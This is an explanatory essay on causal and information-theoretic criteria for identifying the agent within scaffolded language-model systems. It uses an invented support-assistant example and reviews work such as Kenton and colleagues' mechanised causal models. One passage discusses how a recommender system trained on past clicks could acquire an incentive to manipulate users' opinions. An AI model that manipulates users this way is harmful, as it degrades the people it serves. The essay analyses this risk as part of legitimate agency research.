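# Causal and Markov-blanket criteria for finding agents inside composite AI systems

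## What a composite AI system is and what it means to find an agent in it

A composite AI system is built from several parts, at least one of which is a language model (a neural network trained to predict text). Most products that companies now sell as "AI agents" have this form. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, look up an order or keep a record of past conversations. Engineers therefore surround it with ordinary software that supplies its input, carries out the commands in its output and stores what later steps will need.

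Philosophers and computer scientists do not agree on a definition of an agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025) give a common minimum in *Position*: an agent is distinct from its environment, can act, and pursues goals. In a composite system, the whole system may fit that description, or only the model inside it, or nothing at all. Researchers have proposed formal criteria, based on causes, probabilities and information, that could in principle identify the agent by calculation. It is not yet known whether any of these criteria gives a stable answer for systems built around language models.

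### The parts and one pass of the loop

The scaffold is the program around the model, also called the harness, the runtime or the orchestration layer. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and determines when to stop. The other usual parts are a memory store, which holds text between steps, and tools, which are programs that search, run code or change records.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding system why a test fails. One pass of its loop goes as follows:

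1. The scaffold builds a prompt. It joins the standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of the tools, the programmer's request and whatever memory holds from earlier passes.
2. The model produces text. Some of it may be reasoning, and some may be a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as "run this test file".
3. The scaffold parses the text. If it finds a request to finish, it returns the final answer and stops.
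4. If it finds a tool call instead, it runs the tool, here the test.
5. It writes the tool's output into memory, and the next prompt includes that output.

The code for this loop can be very short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints a research prototype's whole loop in 18 lines. Commercial systems add a great deal around the loop but keep the same core. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular coding agents share one loop design. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex adds the model's reasoning and tool calls to the prompt for the next pass, and repeats this until the model emits an event that marks the turn as done.

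The prompt grows with every pass through the loop, but the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so something has to drop or summarise older material. A run can also end for reasons that have little to do with the model's choices. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lists four endings for one system: the model calls a completion tool, the model replies without calling any tool, three attempts at error recovery fail in a row, or the number of passes reaches a preset limit. The scaffold counts the failed attempts and the passes.

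Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, describe the scaffold's state at any moment by four components: the text in the context window, the contents of the memory store, a set of on/off policy flags and the documents that a search has just retrieved. The model receives only part of this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the relation as

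$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)).$$

Here $s_t$ is the full state at step $t$, $c$ is the scaffold's rule for turning that state into a prompt, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible output. The output $a_t$ is a draw from those probabilities. The model has access to $s_t$ only through $c(s_t)$.

### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this division the Cartesian cut. It separates a learned core, which produces plans, reasons and tool calls as text, from an engineered runtime, which turns that text into effects. The name alludes to Descartes' split between mind and body, but the paper uses it only to describe software.

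On the model's side of the cut lie the broad regularities it has learned from text, and with them the ability to break a task down and propose a next step. The runtime's side holds much of what one might have expected to find in the "mind" half:

- the format in which memory is stored and presented
- permissions, such as which tools exist and which of them the model may call
- the rules for retrying after an error
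- the rules for stopping

The model can take these into account only if the runtime writes them into the prompt. If a system has a limit of 50 passes, for example, the model has no information about that limit unless it is in the prompt.

The boundary between model and scaffold is easy to find in the source code, but it marks where one piece of software passes text to another and need not be the boundary of the agent. Control can shift across it without any change to the code. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, the model can learn its own ways of choosing tools, recovering from errors and deciding when to stop. Two systems with identical scaffolds may therefore divide control between model and scaffold quite differently.

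Zhang and Xu's group go further and claim that adaptation, error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the scaffold and never of the model, which seems too strong. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared Claude Code, a full commercial scaffold, with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and does nothing to manage the context. Averaged over four models on the larger of two sets of coding tasks, the pass rates differed by 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). On the 45 hardest tasks, with seven models, the average gap was 0.4 points. Both scaffolds return tool results to the model, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without feedback, but it does suggest that capable models do much of the error recovery themselves.

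### Why anyone wants to locate the agent

One reason to identify the agent is to know what an evaluation has tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 98.6% with a scaffold that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. OpenAI had found the same effect earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% once the system retained reasoning and condensed old messages. OpenAI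 has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs show the same effect. If the agent is the model alone, one of Astra's two scores misdescribes it, whereas if the agent includes the model's memory, the benchmark tested two agents.

Scaffolds do not always matter this much. Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on one coding benchmark of 45.9% under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. Liu and Han object that most such comparisons rest on single runs. On their hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. There were exceptions. The scaffold OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another. The scaffold probably mattered more in the games because the official one discarded the model's reasoning, whereas all three coding scaffolds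 keep the conversation history in some form. Even when a part of the system affects the score, it isn't necessarily part of the agent that earned it.

Another reason to identify the agent is to know what to monitor. The terminal system with the four endings also has a component that analyses what worked in a run and another that writes the lessons into a "playbook" for later requests. The system may therefore handle the same request differently next week, even though the model's weights never change. Someone who counts the playbook as part of the agent would have to test it again, while someone who equates the agent with the model would see no need to. Monitoring the memory store is not enough either, because a privacy rule can be in the store without reaching the prompt from which the model chooses an action, as Perrier and Bennett (2026) point out. The system might recite the rule correctly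 when a tester asks about it and still act without it. They prove that this can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

Where an agent ends also matters for assigning responsibility. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports tests of several models on banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and scaffold. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, but 82.1%, or about 18 fewer cases, when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching for it. For another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, the choice of scaffold made no detectable difference, though the evidence that scaffold effects differ between models is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Suppose a bank deploys the first model with the search scaffold, and one of the extra errors harms a customer. The model's developer can point to the 93.6% achieved with the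 other scaffold, and the bank can reply that a different model would have avoided the error. Any legal scheme that counts AI agents would also need a rule for where each one ends.

### Three questions and a determinate answer

Ordinary usage doesn't settle what counts as the agent in a composite AI system, because people use the word in three ways. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "an agent" for the scaffold and the model working together. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* describes the agent as repeatedly interacting with the language model, so the agent there is the program that calls the model. Philosophers often ask about the model by itself.

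It helps to split the problem into separate questions.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not autonomous agents. On their account, an autonomous agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and itself start and sustain its interaction with the world. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. This conclusion depends on embodied theories of mind, which require more of an agent than most engineers would. It also concerns the model rather than the whole system. A scaffold that calls the model every hour without any user would change the facts relevant to the third condition without changing the model.

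Perrier and Bennett's 2025 paper describes two systems that call the same model but use different memory stores, which may partly overlap. One can count these systems as two agents or as one agent with two memory stores.

A candidate is a set of components proposed as the agent, such as the model alone or the model with its memory store. Candidates can nest, as these two do. If both meet a criterion, then by that criterion the system contains an agent, but it is unclear whether the smaller candidate is a second agent or just a part of the larger one. This leaves open how many agents there are and which components belong to each.

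An answer is determinate if it specifies whether there is an agent, how many there are and what belongs to each, and if it stays the same under equally reasonable modelling choices. Suppose two analysts use the same criterion, but one records the system once per model call and the other once per word of output. If the first identifies the agent as the model with its memory, the second identifies it as the model alone, and neither has a better reason for their choice of interval, then the criterion has not given a determinate answer. A stable finding that there is no agent would count as determinate. A good criterion needs more than stability, because a rule that classified every object as an agent would always find an agent but would not distinguish agents from anything else.

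### The tools

A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the coding example, the prompt affects the model's text, the text affects the tool call, and the call affects the tool's result. In the standard theory, arrows cannot form a cycle, so the graph of a looping system needs a separate copy of each variable for every pass, with an arrow from the first pass's result to the second pass's prompt.

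An observation records the value a variable happens to take. An intervention sets the value from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The two can give different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all tasks are hard, that the model searches the web on 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, and that it solves 40% of hard tasks and 90% of easy ones whether it searches or not. In the logs, runs with a search succeed 50% of the time and runs without one 80%, so searching looks harmful. But 65% of runs succeed whether the scaffold forces a search on every run or blocks all searches. In symbols, $P(\text{success} \mid \text{search})$ is 0.50 and $P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{search}))$ is 0.65.

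Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. If the model's text affects a tool only through the tool call, then the text and the tool's result are independent given the call. Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. A tool crash and an impatient user may be unrelated, but once we know that a run ended early, ruling out a crash makes an impatient user more likely.

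Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. If someone reports the toss of a fair coin and gets it wrong 10% of the time, the report carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the toss. The measure is symmetric, so it does not show which variable affects which. The conditional version, $I(X;Y \mid Z)$, is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$.

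### Three families of criteria

In a causal test of adaptation, the analyst looks for a part of the system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The analyst changes how actions lead to outcomes, gives the system a chance to respond, and checks whether the rule behind its decisions has changed.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of everything outside. The concept comes from statistics. The free-energy literature, which began in neuroscience, uses it to separate a system from its environment.

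Alignment researchers have proposed boundary measures, which start with a candidate agent and a division of its boundary into perceptions and actions. The aim is to measure how much information enters the candidate without passing through its perceptions, and how much leaves without passing through its actions.

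## Choosing the variables and the time step

An analyst has to decide which quantities to record, and how often, before running a causal test, looking for a Markov blanket or measuring what crosses a boundary. The criteria do not specify either. An AI system's logs provide an obvious first list, but two analysts with the same logs can still disagree about whether, for example, the tool the model called and the tool that ran are one variable or two. Their choice can change which component is identified as the agent.

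### The support assistant

A small invented system, the support assistant, makes the effects of such choices easy to calculate. It answers customers' tickets using a language model, a stored note about the customer and two tools. A separate program, the gateway, receives the model's calls and runs the tools. One ticket involves seven variables:

- $T$, the ticket
- $R$, the stored note
- $C$, the prompt, which the scaffold builds from the ticket and the note
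- $D$, the tool that the model calls (0 or 1)
- $L$, the language of the reply
- $X$, the tool that the gateway actually runs (0 or 1)
- $U$, which is 1 if the ticket is solved and 0 if not

The arrows of the causal graph are

$$T \to C,\quad R \to C,\quad C \to D,\quad C \to L,\quad D \to X,\quad X \to U.$$

The gateway runs the tool that was called with probability 0.75 and the other tool with probability 0.25. Tool 1 solves the ticket with probability 0.9 and tool 0 with probability 0.1, regardless of the ticket's contents. A call to tool 1 therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and a call to tool 0 with probability 0.30.

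The note stores the customer's language as one bit, English or French. At each step, with probability 0.2, a second program overwrites the bit with the result of a new coin toss. The next reply copies its language from the current note with probability 0.9.

The 0.75 and the 0.9 for the tools come from an example in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). In that example, a mouse on ice goes left or right, slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and looks for cheese that is on the right with probability 0.9. Everything else about the assistant is made up, and the results calculated for it below are illustrations, not findings about a real product.

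### What makes a variable usable

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that matter to the analyst, either as means of influence or for their own sake. They also set some formal conditions.

The analyst must know how to measure each variable and how to set it. In a scaffold, both are usually easy. The logs contain the prompt, the call and the gateway's record of what it ran. A programmer can restore the saved state of a run, edit one line of the prompt and run the rest again. Setting $D$ takes a few lines of code that replace the model's call before it reaches the gateway. But replay cannot undo an email that a customer has already read, so the analyst needs simulated customers and test copies of the tools. Some variables that an analyst might want to use don't meet the requirement. There is no agreed way to measure "what the model intends", and the logs won't contain the model's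 reasoning if its provider hides it.

The same condition applies to mechanisms. An object-level variable, such as $D$, takes a value in each run. A mechanism variable fixes how an object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for $X$ is the gateway's rule, with its reliability of 0.75, and the mechanism for $D$ is the rule that leads from prompts to tool calls. Measuring a mechanism takes many runs. After 300 tickets, an estimate of the gateway's reliability would still have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. To set a mechanism, the analyst performs a mechanism intervention, which is a lasting change that an adaptive system can respond to, such as a change in how the gateway treats all later tickets. This takes more time or money than a replay, because the analyst has to wait for the response or pay for the retraining that produces it.

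The values of a variable must cover every possible outcome, and no two of them may hold at once. The support assistant always calls exactly one tool, so 0 and 1 are enough for $D$, but a real assistant might call neither tool or both. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, illustrate the problem with a story in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. If a single variable is 1 when Suzy's rock hits and 0 when Billy's does, the causal model cannot represent both rocks hitting, or neither, and the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw. A system that can call both tools in one pass likewise needs a separate variable for each tool.

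How many values a variable needs depends on the rest of the graph. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only to a solid push. A variable with two values, solid push or no solid push, is enough to explain whether the door opens. If the graph also includes an alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push. Similarly, an analyst who adds the gateway's error messages to the graph may have to give $D$ a value for malformed calls.

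Variables must also be logically independent, meaning that no value of one may rule out a value of another by definition. Kenton's group takes this condition from Halpern and Hitchcock. "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" fail it, because nobody can make the first false and the second true. In a scaffold, this failure tends to occur when one piece of text contains another. If one variable is the model's whole output and another is the tool call written in that output, the analyst can't change the call while holding the output fixed. $R$ and $C$ meet the condition even though the prompt normally repeats the note, because a programmer can alter the copy in the prompt without changing the store.

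### The time step

The graph of a looping system needs a separate copy of each variable for each pass through the loop. Halpern and Hitchcock give an example of what goes wrong without these copies. A careless camper will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and he will start a fire if he goes. A single variable for "fire at some time" gives equations with no solution. A variable with three values (no fire, fire in May, fire in June) gives a solution but wrongly implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping. Separate variables for fire in May and fire in June avoid both problems.

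The analyst must then decide how far apart in time the copies of a variable should be. In the support assistant, the note is the same after one step with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. After $k$ steps the probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^k,$$

because with probability $0.8^k$ nothing has overwritten the note, and otherwise its value is a coin toss. An analyst who records every step finds that the current note carries 0.531 bits about the next one. One who records every tenth step finds about 0.008 bits and could reasonably conclude that the assistant has no memory.

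A long interval can also produce apparent links that the system doesn't contain. At one-step intervals, the next note and the next reply each match the current note with probability 0.9. They are independent given the current note, so both match it with probability 0.81. At two-step intervals, each matches the earlier note with probability 0.82, but both match it with probability 0.73, whereas independence would give 0.67. The extra agreement comes from the note at the skipped step, which affected both. An analyst who never saw that note might draw an arrow between the later note and the reply.

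The length of an episode also determines what counts as adaptation. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the mouse plays the same game many times and can learn only between games. A change that lasts for a single game is an object-level intervention, which the mouse has no time to adapt to, while a change that holds for every game is a mechanism intervention. They illustrate this with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. When the graph shows each round separately, arrows run from the first round's choice and reward to the decision rule used in the second. When they drop that choice and reward and merge the two rounds' mechanisms, the graph has a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the program's decision rule.

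Suppose a more capable support assistant sees tool 1 fail and then tries tool 0 on the same ticket. If an episode is one pass of the loop, the assistant has changed its choice of tool in response to an earlier episode. If an episode is one ticket, the assistant has followed a fixed rule, "try 1, then 0", without adapting.

The boundary of a system may also depend on the time step. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a finite region inside a larger computation. The region's boundary is the part of its surroundings one must know, along with the region's own state, to work out its state $k$ steps later. This boundary typically grows with $k$. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, a cell's next state depends on its 8 neighbours, and its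 state two steps later depends on the 24 nearest cells. The paper's proof that such a region is equivalent to an agent interacting with an environment requires a value of $k$ at which the boundary coincides with the region's inputs. For a language model with its memory store, the boundary for one pass may be just the material in the prompt. Over ten passes, it would also include the sources of every tool result and customer reply that arrives in between.

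One pass of the loop is a sensible default time step for the variables inside a scaffold, because the program acts once per pass. It is less natural for parts that run on their own schedule, such as a program that tidies the memory overnight.

### Leaving variables out

Kenton and colleagues' criterion sorts variables into decisions, utilities and chance variables. A decision is a variable whose rule changes when its consequences change. A utility is a variable that a decision's rule responds to for its own sake, so it serves as a goal. All other variables are chance variables. These labels depend on which variables the model includes, as the group shows with the design of a thermometer.

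If a modeller records a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. This is because the designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory read blueprints by another convention, or if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision, because the factory would produce a different thermometer if the temperature scale changed. If the modeller records the blueprint and the thermometer but not whether the readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility.

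These modellers mean different things by the thermometer's "mechanism", so they do not contradict one another. In the first model, it is the relation between blueprint and product. In the second, it is how often the factory produces each kind of thermometer, which includes the effects of everything the designer does.

The support assistant behaves the same way. We assume its owner retrains the model after every lasting change, so the model always calls the tool more likely to succeed. (Whether a model adapts without retraining is a separate question.) When all seven variables are included, $D$ is the decision and $U$ is the utility.

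Without $D$, an arrow runs from the prompt straight to $X$, the tool that runs. At first tool 1 runs on 75% of tickets. If the two tools swap success rates, the retrained model calls tool 0, and tool 1 runs on 25%. The rule that produces $X$ has changed in response to $U$, so $X$ becomes the decision. An analyst who looked for the component that produces $X$ would find the gateway, whose code never changed. The analyst also couldn't ask whether the model adapts to an unreliable gateway, because the gateway's errors are now part of the decision rule.

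If the analyst keeps $D$ and leaves out $U$, the model still responds to the gateway. If the gateway started running the wrong tool most of the time, the retrained model would call tool 0 to get tool 1. Because the graph has nothing downstream of $X$, running tool 1 looks like a goal in its own right. If the analyst leaves out both $D$ and $U$, no decision remains.

| Variables recorded | Decision | Utility |
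|---|---|---|
| All seven | Tool called ($D$) | Ticket solved ($U$) |
| All except $D$ | Tool run ($X$) | Ticket solved ($U$) |
| All except $U$ | Tool called ($D$) | Tool run ($X$) |
| All except $D$ and $U$ | None | None |

Leaving out $L$ changes nothing, since the language of the reply has no effect on whether the ticket is solved.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. Following earlier work in philosophy, they treat an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. A reference frame is the set of commitments an observer must make before deciding whether a system has these properties.

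Their argument about the boundary uses a neural network that learns by reinforcement. One can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, and this choice changes quantities such as the best available policy. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton's group and claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables yields an agent and another does not, but they give no example. The thermometer isn't an example, because every modeller found a decision. The last row of the table would be one if leaving out both $D$ and $U$ is plausible.

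Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if that were its aim. A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if adaptation means any change in output, but not if it means a change in the rule. The assistant that tries tool 1 and then tool 0 raises the same difficulty.

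Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They give no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They make a good case that an observer has to make some commitments before measuring agency, but calling those commitments arbitrary is a much stronger claim. Behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's goals, as they note, but interventions can rule some out. If someone rewired the heater so that the thermostat's setting now produced 15°, a broken thermostat would carry on as before, which is evidence that it wasn't aiming at 20°.

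Whether a system counts as an agent need not depend on the frame, even though the verdict on each property can. A system that lacked one of the properties in every plausible frame would not be an agent in any of them. Barandiaran and Almendros' claim that a language model is not the product of its own activity could be an example, since it doesn't seem to depend on which variables an analyst records.

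Velocity is also relative to a frame, and physicists still find it useful. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Adding or subtracting the train's velocity converts one figure into the other, and the difference between two passengers' velocities is the same in both frames.

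Agency has a partial counterpart to the conversion rule. According to Kenton and colleagues, if a model omits a decision, the variables it directly affects are labelled decisions instead, and if a model omits a utility, its direct causes are labelled utilities. Knowing which decision or utility a model omits therefore lets us predict how its labels will differ. Some changes of variables don't affect the labels at all. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) discusses systems that two different sets of variables describe equally well. In the support assistant, we could replace $X$ with a variable $E$ that records whether the gateway ran the tool that was called. $D$ and $E$ together carry the same information as $D$ and $X$. The chain from $D$ through $X$ to $U$ becomes a graph in which $D$ and $E$ both point to $U$, but $D$ is still the decision and $U$ is still the utility.

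The comparison fails in the last row of the table. Anyone can convert the passenger's velocity from one frame to another, but an analyst without $D$ and $U$ has lost information, and no rule recovers the decision from the remaining variables. A criterion that depends on the choice of variables can still be useful. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that this choice is partly subjective, but that once it is made, the world determines which equations hold between the variables. Two analysts with the same list should therefore reach the same verdict, which is informative as long as they state the list. The verdict would be determinate only if it also stayed the same under any other equally reasonable list.

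### Better and worse choices

Some lists of variables are more reasonable than others. In the bottle example, two people throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock add variables for which rock hits, and then only Suzy's throw is a cause. The larger model is better because it can distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together. They conclude that a model can decide between two possible causes only if it has a variable whose value depends on which one is the actual cause.

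Similarly, we should be able to decide between two candidate agents only if the model includes a variable that separates them. $D$ separates the language model from the gateway. Someone who only wants to know how often tool 1 runs can reasonably leave $D$ out, but not someone who wants to know which of the two components is the agent.

A verdict is also more credible if it stays the same as the analyst adds variables. Halpern and Hitchcock say that if the verdict stops changing after some point, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it stopped. For example, *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) reports that Suzy's throw is still a cause, and Billy's still isn't, in a model with separate variables for separate times.

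Convenience is a less reliable basis for choosing variables. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* defends choosing them according to the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Analysts often have no alternative, but this can bias what they find. A scaffold writes its logs at the points where one program passes something to another, so an analyst who uses only the logged variables will tend to find agents whose boundaries match those of the software, and may never test for agents with other boundaries.

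For the support assistant, these standards favour keeping both $D$ and $U$, but they don't determine where the graph should end. The owner might want solved tickets only because satisfied customers renew their contracts, so a graph that included renewals could make them the utility instead. A graph that included the owner's choice of training data could move the decision out of the assistant, as adding the blueprint did for the thermometer.

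## Testing whether a part adapts to the effects of its actions

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is the rule or rules by which a system chooses its actions. To apply this definition to the support assistant, an experimenter could swap what the two tools do, give the assistant a chance to respond, and check whether the model starts calling the other tool.

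The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to maximize profit, and it would set a different one if it learned that its customers reacted to prices differently. Kenton's group contrasts the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it isn't an agent because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

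The group still uses the definition, but it now describes its method for finding agents more cautiously, as working for a given set of variables and under certain assumptions.

### Why observation is not enough

An earlier definition, from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), uses only a system's observed behaviour and needs no experiments. It compares two descriptions of that behaviour. A device description lists which outputs follow from which inputs, while an agent description gives the function that the system optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is a device or an agent. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid.

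Kenton's group reads this as a definition based on compression, in which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly by stating its goal. They object that a goal can't shorten the description of a system with only a few possible behaviours, because a plain description is already about as short as it can be. They also object that the method may count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does.

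The support assistant has both problems. Suppose its logs show 1,000 calls, all to tool 1. The hypotheses "it always calls tool 1" and "it calls the tool more likely to solve the ticket" both predict every call, so under Bayes' rule their relative probability stays the same, however many more such calls we log. If we swap the tools and retrain the model, a single call can separate the hypotheses, because the first predicts tool 1 and the second predicts tool 0. Orseau's method could in principle use that call too. Its weakness here comes more from the lack of an experiment than from the formula, and it may be the only option for a system that nobody can experiment on.

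As another alternative, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. The assistant and its owner's retraining might qualify, since together they move towards solved tickets. But as Kenton's group points out, Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint also proposes that one should be able to redirect the system towards other targets. This doesn't locate the agent either, because changing almost any part of the assistant changes how many tickets it solves. The adaptation test is more selective because it looks for the part whose own rule changes in response to a change elsewhere.

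### From influence diagrams to mechanised models

The formal test grew out of work on causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that show decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and chance variables as circles. If there are several agents, each has its own colour, and the model is called a causal game. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues used single-agent diagrams to work out which variables an agent has an incentive to control. Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed the general theory of causal games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023).

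In all this work, the modeller decides which nodes are squares. The diagram can then show what the agent would want to influence, but not whether the modeller was right to draw an agent there. Kenton's group wanted to derive the nodes' shapes and colours from experiments instead.

The test uses a mechanised structural causal model. In an ordinary structural causal model, an equation gives each variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. A mechanised model adds a node for each variable's mechanism, written with a tilde. Here, $\tilde D$ is the model's rule for calling tools, $\tilde X$ is the gateway's rule, and $\tilde U$ is how the chance of a solved ticket depends on the tool that ran.

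The resulting graph has three kinds of arrow: those between object-level variables, such as $D \to X$; those from a mechanism to the variable it governs, such as $\tilde X \to X$; and those between mechanisms. Cycles may occur only among the mechanisms, as when two players in a game each adapt to the other's rule.

Much of the research on causal machine learning assumes that there are no arrows between mechanisms, an assumption known as the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In the standard example, countries differ in altitude, but the physical relation between altitude and air temperature is the same in all of them. The gateway satisfies the principle because changing the tools doesn't alter its code, but the model's rule violates it if the owner retrains the model whenever the tools change. Kenton's group concludes that the principle fails for an agent's decision rule.

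An arrow such as $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ means that the rule for calling a tool depends on what usually follows from a call, which the owner or the model can learn from earlier tickets. It doesn't mean that a ticket's outcome affects the call made on that same ticket, which would run backwards in time because the model calls the tool before the ticket is solved.

Drawing the mechanisms can change the conclusions of a safety analysis. Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender system that would have no incentive to manipulate its users' opinions. It would choose content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. In the influence diagram, the user's later opinion has no effect on the predicted clicks, so the system seems to gain nothing by changing it. Kenton's group points out that if developers train the predictor on past users'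 clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictor, and so changes what the system recommends. The system's policy therefore depends on how its content influences people. Everitt's group probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, but the influence diagram is the same for both. According to Kenton's group, this sort of analysis can be trusted only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

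### What makes an edge terminal

An arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ shows that the model's rule responds to the gateway, but not why. The model might have the goal of running a particular tool, or it might respond to the gateway only because the gateway affects the ticket. To distinguish these cases, the analyst cuts a variable off from its causes and checks whether the response persists.

The cut is called a structural mechanism intervention. It changes the mechanism of a variable $V$ so that $V$ no longer depends on its object-level parents:

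$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}^V, do(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid do(\tilde V = \tilde v)).$$

For example, we could reprogram the gateway to ignore the model's call and either choose a tool by coin toss or always run tool 1. Like any mechanism intervention, both changes have to last long enough for the model to adapt.

An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

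1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ in at least some cases after the analyst has cut the children of $W$ off from $W$.
2. $\tilde V$ never responds to $\tilde W$ once the analyst has cut the children of $V$ off from $V$.

If the response persists when $W$ has no further effects, then $W$ matters for its own sake. If the response disappears when $V$ has no effects, then $V$'s rule was responding because of what $V$ could cause.

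A part that responds for no purpose shows why the cut below $V$ is needed. Suppose the gateway shared a server with the tools, and some changes to the tools slowed the server and made the gateway run the wrong tool more often. The gateway's rule would then respond to the tools' mechanism. But it would still respond if tickets were solved at the same rate whichever tool ran, because the errors come from the slow server, not from any effect on tickets. The edge would not be terminal, and the gateway would not become a decision.

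### Running the test on the support assistant

The variables $D$, $X$ and $U$ are enough to show the whole procedure. Let $p$ be the probability that the gateway runs the tool that the model called. Let $q$ be the probability that tool 1 solves the ticket, and let tool 0 solve it with probability $1-q$. The chances of success are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{call to tool 1:}\quad & pq + (1-p)(1-q),\\
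\text{call to tool 0:}\quad & p(1-q) + (1-p)q.
\end{aligned}$$

The difference between them is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. In the assistant as built, $p$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 0.9, so the difference is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and tool 1 is the better call. As before, retraining after every lasting change ensures the model makes the better call. If the tools tie, it calls tool 1.

The first stage is leave-one-out causal discovery. To test for an arrow from $W$ to $V$, the analyst fixes every other variable, changes $W$ and checks whether the distribution of $V$ changes. Any such change must be a direct effect of $W$, because the other variables are fixed. For example, changing the call changes which tool runs, so there is an arrow $D \to X$. But when the analyst forces the gateway to run tool 1, changing the call does not change the ticket, so there is no arrow $D \to U$.

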